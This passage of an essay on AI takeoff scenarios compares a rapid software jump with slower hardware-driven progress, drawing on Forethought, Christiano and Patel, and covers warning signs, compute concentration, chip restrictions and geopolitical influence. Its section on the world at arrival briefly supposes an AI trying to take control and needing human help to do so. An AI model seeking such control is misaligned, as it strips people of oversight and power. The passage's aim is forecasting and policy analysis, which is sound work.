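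Broad progress would also give more warning than a software jump. Chip factories are visible during construction, and ASML's customers order chipmaking machines long before they use them. If AI took over ordinary jobs, the change would show up in employment and output figures. A software jump could happen in existing data centres without increasing their power use. The company developing the AI would have the best evidence and might withhold it, as Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence. Forethought's November podcast discusses the case for making such data public.

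Forethought thinks a software explosion would most probably happen in the United States, where most AI compute is, and might leave a single company far ahead. If AI also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence through their parts of the supply chain. If it needed many more chips, China, Saudi Arabia and other countries that can build industry quickly would matter more.

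However, dependence on hardware might not keep many developers in the race. In the interview *Dylan Patel*, chip industry analyst Patel (2026) says Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. Their suppliers could still bargain with them or refuse to sell. A software jump also wouldn't necessarily keep power in one country, because a thief can copy software far more easily than a chip factory. Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. He warns that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

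The world would also be very different when superhuman AI arrived on each path. After a rapid software jump, factories, hospitals and armies would be much as they are now. People would have had little time to strengthen computer networks, prepare for new weapons or learn how advanced AI behaves, and they would not have merged with AI, as Kurzweil hoped they would. But the AI would still depend on people to repair machines and deliver supplies, unless it could quickly replace them. After decades of broad progress, people would have better defences and more experience, but robots might already run most of industry, so an AI trying to take control would need less human help. A slower arrival is safer only if people use the time well and keep control of the machines they build.

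Governments could slow broad progress by restricting chips, because every stage needs more of them. If compute would otherwise double every seven months, a ban on new chips would leave it at less than a third of its expected level after one year and about a tenth after two. Chip restrictions would do less against a jump in capability that came from better software. For example, a rule that applies to training runs above 10^26 operations would not cover an equally capable model once better software reduced the training required to 10^23.

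Chips would still matter during a software jump. A developer that stole its rival's latest methods but had a tenth of the chips would still need software ten times as efficient to have the same effective compute. If research depends heavily on large experiments, a shortage of chips would also slow the discovery of better software. If small experiments are enough, governments would have to control the chips already in data centres, or the research itself, to have much effect.

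### If software jumps and then waits for hardware

Progress could also combine the two paths. In what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further rapid progress has to wait for hardware. Some progress would continue during the wait unless chip production stopped. If compute kept doubling every seven months, hardware alone would provide another thousandfold gain in just under six years. If AI halved the doubling time, that gain would take about three years.

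Developers would probably turn first to whatever could help soonest, such as new chip designs that factories can make with their existing machines. Those might arrive within a year. New printing machines and factories would come later, unless AI had found much quicker ways to build them. Software might also start improving again, because larger training runs could benefit from algorithms that were useless on the old stock of chips. Progress might then come in several bursts, as each larger stock of chips made further software improvements possible.

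The balance of power could shift during the wait for better hardware. A leading developer that had reached the limits of its software would find it harder to stay ahead, since rivals could reach the same limits or steal its methods. Chip-makers and the countries where they work would gain influence because every developer would need their chips. Governments would have time to act, but they might already face a dangerous AI. A thousandfold gain beyond today's models might be enough for a large-scale cyberattack.

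The hardware loops might start quickly enough that nobody notices a pause after the software gains. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and AI uses its new abilities to shorten the delays in chip-making before software progress slows down.

A pause would also be hard for outsiders to interpret. Progress might have slowed because software had reached the limit of existing chips, or only because the developer was waiting for a long training run to finish. Governments that took the pause to mean the danger had passed could miss the period when restricting new chips would be most effective.
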